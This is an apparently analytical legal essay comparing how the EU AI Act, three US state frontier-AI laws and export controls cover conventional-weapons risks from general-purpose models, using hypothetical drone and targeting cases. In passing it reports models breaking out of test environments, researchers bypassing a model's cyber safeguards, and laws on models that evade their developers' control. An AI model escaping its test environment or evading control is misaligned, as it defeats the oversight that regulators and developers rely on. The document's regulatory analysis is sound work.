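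The Act lets providers argue that a model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even if its capabilities are among the highest. The company might argue on this basis that a model on one closed military network cannot spread harm across a value chain. However, the Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason, and the Code gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a mitigation. The Commission could therefore treat the single-customer contract as a mitigation and still apply the systemic-risk duties to the model.

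Who the provider is depends on how the ministry obtains the model. A company that builds the model and sells it to the ministry is the provider. A public authority can also be a provider if it has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. A ministry that commissions a model and keeps it, however, does not supply it to anyone. Its model might still count as placed on the market under the Commission's approach to internal use if it affected people's rights in the EU, for instance in surveillance. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of a commercial activity, and the ministry could also invoke the member states' powers over national security.

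### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

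In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission has not named them. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data.

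The requests followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting in the German trade publication etailment. It adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, whereas Mondaq links that number to copyright and training data. Both accounts treat the requests as a preliminary step, and Arab 48 notes that they do not establish a breach.

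None of the topics in these accounts is specific to weapons, but the AI Office has independent scientists to advise it on new risks. A panel of 60 experts held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can alert the Commission to a model that it thinks should carry the systemic-risk duties.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by the end of July. X had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the market, but it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own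 measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that assesses the four compulsory risks and documents its search for others therefore has little reason to expect questions about conventional weapons, unless the AI Office decides to raise them.

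### The drone builders and the ministry

In case 1, a private group uses the model to build drones that carry conventional explosives. No military exemption applies, because the group is not acting for a government. The provider must assess the model for systemic risks, but the four compulsory risk categories do not cover the group's project. The drones are not CBRN weapons, and the group is not planning a cyberattack or a manipulation campaign and remains in control of both the drones and the model.

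Any duty to test would therefore have to come from the search for further risks. The provider would need to ask whether leading models help drone builders much more than older models or ordinary manuals do, and whether many groups could use that help to cause harm on a scale that affects the EU. If it answered yes to both, it would have to write a scenario, run an evaluation and decide how much help was acceptable. Otherwise, it could record its reasons and stop.

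The Code's rules on incidents are broader and can require a report about a weapon that nobody had to test for before the attack. If the group's drones seriously injured someone, and a provider that had signed the Code knew or reasonably suspected that its model had contributed, the provider would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement.

In case 2, a defence ministry uses the model to rank targets. The provider's duties continue, but it probably doesn't have to test how accurately the model distinguishes a military lorry from a school bus. A wrong ranking in a foreign war has no obvious impact on the Union market. It also isn't a loss of control in the Code's sense, because the ministry can still correct the model or switch it off, even if the commander approves its suggestions without much thought. The manipulation tests might show that the model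 can deceive a decision-maker, but they would not measure ordinary errors.

Under the Code, providers should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which customers will build the model. A provider that has signed a contract for targeting work can foresee the ministry's system, and the Code lists unreliable performance and unsuitable applications among the possible sources of systemic risk. But the provider may know very little about a classified system, and it only has to document what it knows about how customers integrate its model. The ministry knows how the system works, but the AI Act does not require it to test the system or tell the provider how it performs.

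## Catastrophic risk in the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each define "catastrophic risk" by a closed list, so an attack that kills hundreds of people in a way not on the list falls outside the definition. The laws therefore don't require developers to search for other risks, whereas providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones.

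California's law, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, came first. New York and Illinois then adopted its definition nearly word for word.

### The California definition

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material". The law defines neither word. The assessment comes before any attack, so the developer has to judge what might happen.
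2. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model doesn't have to be the main cause. Because storage counts, harm that someone does with stolen weights can qualify.
3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or damage to property would exceed one billion dollars. Deaths and injuries count together, so an attack with 20 dead and 31 seriously injured is large enough.
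4. The harm would arise from "a single incident".
5. In that incident the model would do one of three things: help with a CBRN weapon, commit certain acts without supervision, or evade control.

Under the CBRN route, the model must give someone "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. Under the unsupervised-conduct route, it must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Under the evasion route, it must evade the control of its developer or user.

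Only the CBRN route covers a model that helps a human attacker; the other two require the model to carry out the harmful act itself. The definition therefore covers a nerve agent attack carried out with a model's expert help, but not an attack with drone-dropped grenades carried out with just as much help, even if both kill the same number of people. It also excludes a cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model at every step.

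The four crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) also leave out the destruction of property. If an unsupervised drone swarm burned down an oil terminal, causing two billion dollars of damage but no injuries, it would meet the damage threshold, but arson is not one of the four crimes. The billion-dollar test therefore adds little coverage of conventional weapons unless the model also carries out a cyberattack or evades control.

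### The exclusion for the federal government

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from its definition of catastrophic risk. One is risk from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, such as a bomb-making manual on a public website. A rival company's chatbot would not count as such a source. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

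The important exclusion for military use covers "lawful activity of the federal government", whether by a civilian agency or the Pentagon. It does not cover foreign armed forces, state police or private companies.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, but SB 53 has no such wording. A contractor that operates drones for the US Army could argue that its work is federal activity, but a court might disagree, particularly about tests the contractor runs on its own behalf before delivery.

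The exclusion doesn't exempt developers, so a company that sells its model to the Pentagon still has to publish a framework and assess its catastrophic risks other than the excluded ones. The definition of catastrophic risk also still covers unlawful federal activity. This may mean little in practice, because developers assess risks before release and will probably assume that the government will obey the law. SB 53 has no procedure for deciding in advance whether a planned federal use is lawful.

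### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and took no account of where people used them. But in his veto message he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the "potential national security implications" of AI.

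Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what earlier technology, such as search engines, already made possible. SB 53 draws on the group's report.

The July 2025 bill text, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), differed from the final law in ways that affect conventional weapons. It set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and allowed the deaths to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and to engage, "with limited human intervention", in conduct that would be extortion, theft or "a serious or violent felony". Its definition of catastrophic risk had no exclusion for the federal government.

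Legislators rewrote these parts before the bill's last hearings in September. Lowering the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 widened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. Under the July text, a series of small drone attacks could have counted as one scheme, whereas the final text requires each attack to be large enough by itself. A loosely supervised weapon might have met the earlier test of "limited human intervention", but it will be harder to show, as the final text requires, that nobody supervised the weapon in any meaningful way.

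The federal exclusion was a late addition to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes made since the committee first approved the bill, in an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The amended text was dated 5 September. The committee attributed the changes as a group to "opposition concerns" and gave no separate reason for this one, so it is unclear whether anyone asked for the exclusion with weapons in mind.

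The committee explains that each of the three routes represents something that used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might lead a person to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can put the information together and guide the person through making one. That reasoning would also apply to some conventional weapons. Software that keeps a swarm of drones flying when their radio links fail also used to require experts, so this reasoning does not explain why the list omits such software.

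A footnote in the same analysis offers a possible explanation. It notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report does not address lethal autonomous weapons, which the report describes as "typically narrow AI systems specifically developed for that purpose". If legislators shared that view, they had little reason to think about weapons when they wrote a law on general-purpose models. But the footnote is about the scope of a scientific report, so it is weak evidence of what legislators intended. The description also doesn't fit case 3, in which a contractor builds a general-purpose model into a drone.

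### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least one billion dollars in damages, that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon or from a model's conduct without meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the conduct also had to be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime under New York's penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

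That wording was much better suited to conventional weapons than California's. Deliberately burning down an oil terminal would have been such a crime. The text also covered "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime, so it could have applied to a model that helped human killers. If a group left an AI agent alone overnight to design armed drones and order the parts, the agent would be acting without meaningful human intervention, and a person who knowingly did the same work could be guilty of aiding murder.

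The bill treated harm inflicted by a human attacker as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had no exclusion for federal activity.

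New York never applied this version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Under a compromise with Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, she would sign the original bill and the legislature would then pass a second one with the agreed changes. BillTrack50 (2025) dates the first signature to 19 December 2025, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) dates the second to 27 March 2026.

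New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the three routes and the federal exclusion. The amendments removed the wider range of crimes, the words on aiding and abetting, and the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

The remaining differences are mostly procedural. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can require additional reporting. The law applies only to nongovernmental developers, so a government that trains its own frontier model has no duties under it. California's definitions contain no such limit.

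### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, repeats California's three routes and its exclusion for lawful federal activity. The enacted text, Public Act 104-0538, also has the same casualty and damage thresholds. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised.

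Illinois mainly adds an annual audit, starting in 2028, of whether a large developer complies with the law and with its own framework. An auditor will not need to check for a conventional-weapons test unless the law or the framework requires one.

The table compares the definition that the three states now share with the two broader texts from 2025.

| Element | California's bill, July 2025 | New York's act as passed in 2025 | Definition now in the three laws |
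|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Attacks that count together | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No limit to one incident | One incident |
| Help for human attackers | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | CBRN weapons; other serious crimes if the model helps without meaningful human intervention | CBRN weapons |
| Crimes by the model itself | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
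| Human involvement in those crimes | Limited intervention | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Lawful federal activity | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

### Sixty deaths from conventional drones

Suppose that in case 1 the private group attacks an open-air concert and its drones kill 60 people. A developer considering this scenario before releasing its model would have to check it against each of SB 53's elements.

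The risk is probably foreseeable, since armed groups already use drones. Whether it is material depends on how likely such a group is to succeed and how much the model improves its chances. The model's contribution would be material if it wrote flight-control software that the group could not have written itself or found elsewhere. If the model only repeated a parts list from a hobby forum, the exclusion for public information would apply.

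The 60 casualties meet the test because they exceed 50 and all result from one attack. If the same group killed 20 people in each of three cities over a month, the developer could argue that these were three incidents, each too small to meet it.

The scenario fits none of SB 53's routes to catastrophic risk. The explosives are conventional, so the CBRN route does not apply. Members of the group steer the drones and pick the targets, so humans supervise the killing throughout. The model follows its users' instructions and does not evade anyone's control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the developer to set a capability threshold for this kind of help, test for it or report the attack, even if the developer later learns that its model wrote the software.

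A lawyer might argue that the unsupervised-conduct route still applies because a person who knowingly helps a killer can be guilty of murder, so the model's help would itself be murder if a person had given it. That argument is difficult on these facts because the group directs the model and uses its answers. It is harder still in New York, which removed the words on aiding and abetting.

New York's original text would not clearly have covered the attack either. The 60 deaths would have met its threshold only if at least 40 more people had been seriously injured, and the group's supervision of the model would still have been an obstacle. The original text would have made a difference in the variant where an agent does the work alone.

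Changing one fact can bring the case into the current definition, even if the number of deaths stays at 60. If the group loads the drones with a nerve agent and the model gives expert help in making or releasing it, the CBRN route applies. If the group lets the model find and kill people by itself, the murder route might apply.

### A drone that selects its own targets

Case 3 comes closer to the definition of catastrophic risk because the drone selects and attacks targets without human involvement. A single strike that killed more than 50 people would meet the casualty test, and the developer would then have to consider whether the strike would be murder if a human had committed it.

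One difficulty is that SB 53 does not define "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An officer who launches the drone has chosen the time and the area and may have set limits on what it can attack. A court could treat that as meaningful oversight, or it could require human oversight of the choice of each target.

The other difficulty is the meaning of murder. A soldier who kills enemy fighters in accordance with the law of war does not normally commit murder, so a drone that attacked only lawful targets would not meet the definition. A strike on civilians could meet it, but murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and SB 53 does not explain how to apply that to a machine. A human pilot who honestly mistook a school bus for a troop carrier might not have committed murder, so a drone that made the same mistake could also fall outside the definition. Yet one would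 want to test whether the drone recognizes targets reliably.

The customer matters as well:

- If the US armed forces use the drone lawfully, the federal exclusion removes the risk from the definition.
- If they use it unlawfully, the exclusion does not apply, but the developer would have had to foresee the unlawful use.
- If a foreign military uses it, the exclusion does not apply even to a lawful strike. The developer can still argue that a lawful strike is not murder.

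So the same model in the same drone may or may not pose a catastrophic risk under these laws, depending on the customer. A developer that sells access through a contractor may not know who the final customer is.

In case 2, a commander decides which of the ranked targets to attack. The murder route is unlikely to apply as long as the commander really makes that decision, and if the ministry is the Pentagon, the federal exclusion covers its lawful use anyway. If a foreign commander approved every suggestion within seconds, someone could argue that the oversight was not meaningful. Even then, the model would only have ranked the targets, and ranking them is probably not the conduct that kills.

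### What developers have to do

The large developers' main duties concern catastrophic risk. California requires their frameworks to cover capability thresholds and nine other topics, including the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Developers must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

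Large developers publish their summary of results in a transparency report, which must also state how far outside evaluators took part. A substantially modified model needs a new report. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must list in their reports the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The public can find out from this whether a company's standard terms prohibit weapons work. Special terms for one defence customer are arguably not generally applicable, so a company could leave them out.

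Developers may also redact whatever is necessary to protect US national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as security permits. A company that tested its model for military use at the government's request might be able to keep the results out of its public documents.

Incident reporting covers more harm from conventional weapons than assessment does. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury", and any loss of control that kills or injures someone. Neither category requires 50 casualties or one of the three routes. In case 4, if a foreign military steals the weights and runs the model in a drone that kills one person, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It must also alert a suitable authority within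 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

This duty does not apply if the foreign military bought the weights or downloaded them legally, and a developer might never learn what became of stolen ones. California's July draft required developers to report unauthorised access to the weights even if nobody was hurt, but the final text requires a report only after an injury.

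### Critics of the state laws

Some critics think the laws require too little. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls California's law the weaker of the two models New York had to choose from, and attributes changes in that law to pressure from wealthy AI developers. The article also credits New York's legislators with negotiating some stronger measures back into the RAISE Act. A California committee analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and its penalties as much more lenient than those in SB 1047. During drafting, SB 53's maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed.

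The law firm Akerman says neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois addresses this by requiring audits. The auditor must be financially independent and have access to the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts Illinois's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York's amended act. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires disclosure and leaves others to judge whether the product is good.

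The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made a different objection. In a letter quoted by the committee, they argued that SB 53 should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build powerful models. They also wanted the law to state that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. This would matter if the contractor in case 3 retrained the model for its drone.

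The sponsors respond that they chose disclosure deliberately. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented it as a way to show that "safety does not stifle success". In its findings, the legislature added that safety will also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without common rules, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The sponsor of New York's original RAISE Act made a similar argument, quoted on the State Senate's page for the bill, that a requirement for everyone removes the incentive to cut corners.

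These replies reasonably defend disclosure, but they do not explain the choice of risks. A company can disclose only what it has assessed, and stronger audits would not add a risk to the list. Neither Anthropic's letter nor the business groups' letter, as the committee quotes them, mentions conventional weapons.

The three states have different ways of revisiting the list. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review "catastrophic risk". The offices in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' laws in annual reports, which begin in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Another bill published by the New York State Senate would require minimum standards for frameworks, but it also uses the term "catastrophic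 risk", so stricter standards would not by themselves extend coverage to conventional weapons.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override all three laws, because a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for proposals for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge.

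States have continued to legislate while Congress has not. The Springfield Business Journal reported that when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois hold about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for the other 47 states, so the three laws' shared definition of catastrophic risk already affects what developers assess for the whole country.

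All three laws also let the state accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own. California and New York can do this only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois can do it for the whole act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal rules would have to match Illinois's requirements on incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits. A federal standard could still qualify without mentioning conventional weapons, because it would not have to cover risks that the Illinois act leaves out.

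## Export controls on model weights and military end-use rules

A foreign military that runs a model's weights on its own computers, as in case 4, needs nothing further from the developer. Governments use export controls to try to prevent weights from being transferred to such militaries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department controls arms under separate rules.

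### How an export control works

Whether an exporter needs a licence from BIS depends on five things:

1. The item. BIS keeps a list whose numbered entries describe goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics. Anything under BIS's authority that matches no entry goes into a residual class and usually needs no licence.
2. The destination. The same chip may go freely to one country and need a licence for another.
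3. The end user. BIS names some organisations on an Entity List, and other rules cover whole groups, such as armed forces.
4. The end use. Helping to build a chemical weapon is one that requires a licence whatever the item.
5. What the exporter knows. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot ignore obvious warning signs.

A seller can export an ordinary laptop to most buyers without a licence, but needs one if they know it is going to a Chinese military-intelligence unit. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, and so can giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.

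### The US control on closed weights

BIS added model weights to its export control list as entry 4E091 in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a larger regulation on chips and models usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model had reached that threshold. California later adopted the same figure.

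Entry 4E091 had three main exemptions. The first was for published weights. The second was for a closed model built from a published one, if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. A contractor could therefore have tuned an open model for a weapon and kept the result secret without the entry applying. The third was for any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published model, so publishing a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have exempted every closed model below that figure.

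Exporters of covered weights needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists 18 foreign destinations, all US allies or partners, for which BIS would normally approve applications. BIS would normally refuse applications for other destinations. The control also covered weights trained abroad on advanced US chips. A Chinese company would have needed a US licence to pass such weights to another company in China (Simpson Thacher, *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models*, 2025).

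None of this required anybody to test a model. A developer could classify its weights by adding up the computation in its training runs.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, according to the research company Kharon. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation, so 4E091 remained in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later concluded that the press release was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

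BIS removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while BIS collects comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule deleted the entry along with most of the Diffusion Rule. Closed weights remain under BIS's authority like other unlisted technology, so an exporter may still need a licence depending on who will use them and for what.

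### Military end uses and military intelligence

The military end-use rule, 15 CFR 744.21, applies to exports to Russia, Belarus, China and a few other countries. It defines military end use broadly, as building an item into a weapon or using it to support a weapon's development, production, maintenance or operation. Military end users include armed forces, national police and companies that support military end uses. For Russia and Belarus, the rule covers every item under BIS's authority. For China, it covers only items listed in a supplement to the regulations. The supplement doesn't list model weights, so the rule covers them only if they match another entry.

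The neighbouring rule on military intelligence, 744.22, covers every item but fewer users. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the item is for the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces in certain countries, including China and Russia, or for weapons that support those organisations.

A third rule, 744.6, requires US persons to get a licence to support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, or to support military intelligence in the listed countries, even when no US item is involved. An American engineer who tuned a Chinese model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency could break this rule, but the military-intelligence part would not cover tuning the same model for an infantry brigade. BIS proposed wider versions of these rules in July 2024 but had not adopted them when the Trump administration took office.

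BIS applied the same categories to model training in May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models among the documents that accompanied the non-enforcement announcement. In the statement, BIS warned suppliers that they may need a licence if they know a data centre will train a model for a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave US persons a similar warning about supporting such training. The warnings did not cover ordinary military uses, such as guiding an armed drone.

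### Renting computing power

The November 2026 rule goes further than the 2025 guidance because it doesn't depend on a military purpose. Under its new section 744.24, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule counts separate sites together if they work as one. It refers to AI as "super intelligence".

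According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The exporter must also find out whether the immediate customer trains or supplies models for a company from one of these countries.

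One exception covers computing power that runs only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. Exporters don't need a licence for it under the new section, provided that they report the arrangement. The exception depends on what the software is for, and nobody has to measure what the system could do in another use.

BIS's authority to regulate rented computing power is in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to regard such services as outside its regulations and had supported a bill that would have given it this power. Congress has not passed the bill.

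### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce used the military-intelligence rule to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, general-purpose models the company had released days earlier. The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips for China, but never one this broad. The order covered foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

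The letter's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but the events behind it concerned cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, found software vulnerabilities and produced code to demonstrate an attack, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could also find them.

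Outsiders could not tell how Commerce had assessed the military risk. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Commerce to request the technical evaluations behind the finding and ask whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The head of BIS later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

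Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June but reserved the right to bring it back. Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass, and a testing centre within Commerce had tested the safeguards. The company also promised to let the government evaluate future models before release. An export control can therefore lead to testing if the government makes testing part of a deal. The scope of that testing depends on what worried officials, which in this case was whether users could get round safeguards against cyberattacks.

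It remains disputed whether giving someone access to a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers but never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Commerce might answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a very large number of answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because BIS does not treat giving a finished program to foreigners in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court. The dispute does not affect case 4, where the weights leave the company.

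### When a model becomes arms data

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover the weapons and components on the US Munitions List, and software directly related to them. They also cover "technical data", roughly the information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a weapon. The regulations don't mention model weights, so lawyers have to apply these general definitions to them.

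An unmodified general-purpose model probably falls outside the arms rules because its weights are not directly related to any particular weapon, even if the model can answer questions about many. If the contractor in case 3 retrains the model on restricted flight-test data from its armed drone, the new weights are software for one weapon, and a user might be able to extract the restricted data from them. Either fact could bring the weights under the rules. The Munitions List also includes flight-control systems that let drones swarm, so a model tuned to coordinate a swarm could qualify as part of such a system.

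If a model is tuned on military manuals to draft orders for staff officers, its weights may not be technical data, because the manuals are public and drafting orders is not tied to a particular weapon. A US company could still need approval to help a foreign army build that model into a weapon, because the regulations treat such help as a "defense service".

Classification under the arms rules depends on what the developer made the weights for and what went into them. An untuned model that could coordinate a swarm just as well would probably fall outside those rules.

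### Article 4 of the EU regulation and the international lists

Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers items that are not on any EU control list. An exporter needs authorisation if its national authority tells it that the item may be intended for CBRN weapons or missiles that can carry them, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

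The EU definition of military end use is narrower than the American one. It covers building an item into something on a national list of military goods, and using certain equipment and unfinished products to make or maintain such goods. A model built into an armed drone fits this definition, but a separate tool that ranks targets for a commander may not, unless the tool is itself on the military list. Under the US rule, an item qualifies if it supports a weapon's operation.

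Most of the world's armed forces are in countries that are not under an arms embargo, so this part of Article 4 does not affect sales to them. It is uncertain whether China counts as embargoed, because the EU's 1989 embargo was a political declaration and the Regulation's definition requires a formal decision by the Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council.

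Countries normally coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide by consensus which dual-use goods and arms to control, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. The members had not agreed on an entry for model weights by 2025, and the EU did not add one when it updated its list that year. A country that acts alone in controlling weights can stop its developers from selling them abroad, but the buyer may find a comparable model elsewhere.

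### Screening customers and measuring models

| Rule | What it can cover in AI | What the supplier has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091, removed in November 2026 | Closed weights above 10^26 operations | Computation used, destination, buyer's headquarters |
| 744.21, military end use | Any unpublished weights for Russia or Belarus; for China, only items in the supplement | Whether the user or the use is military |
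| 744.22, military intelligence | Any unpublished weights for the listed countries | Whether the weights are for military intelligence |
| 744.6, US persons | Help with mass-destruction weapons or military intelligence | What the help is for |
| 744.24, data centres | Chips used to supply computing power | Who owns the customers and how much power they use |
| US arms regulations | Weights directly related to a weapon | What the weights were made for and from |
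| Article 4 of the EU regulation | Unlisted items, including software | Nothing in advance, but it must report a prohibited use it is aware of |

Each of these rules requires facts about the customer, the transaction or how the weights were produced, but does not require the developer to measure how well the model plans a drone's route or distinguishes a tank from a bus.

There is a good argument for this approach, because a government can block the sale of a model to a hostile army without knowing which of the model's abilities the army would use. Screening also works for a product with thousands of possible uses, most of them untested. A developer would have little reason to trust a capability test whose result a better prompt could overturn a month later.

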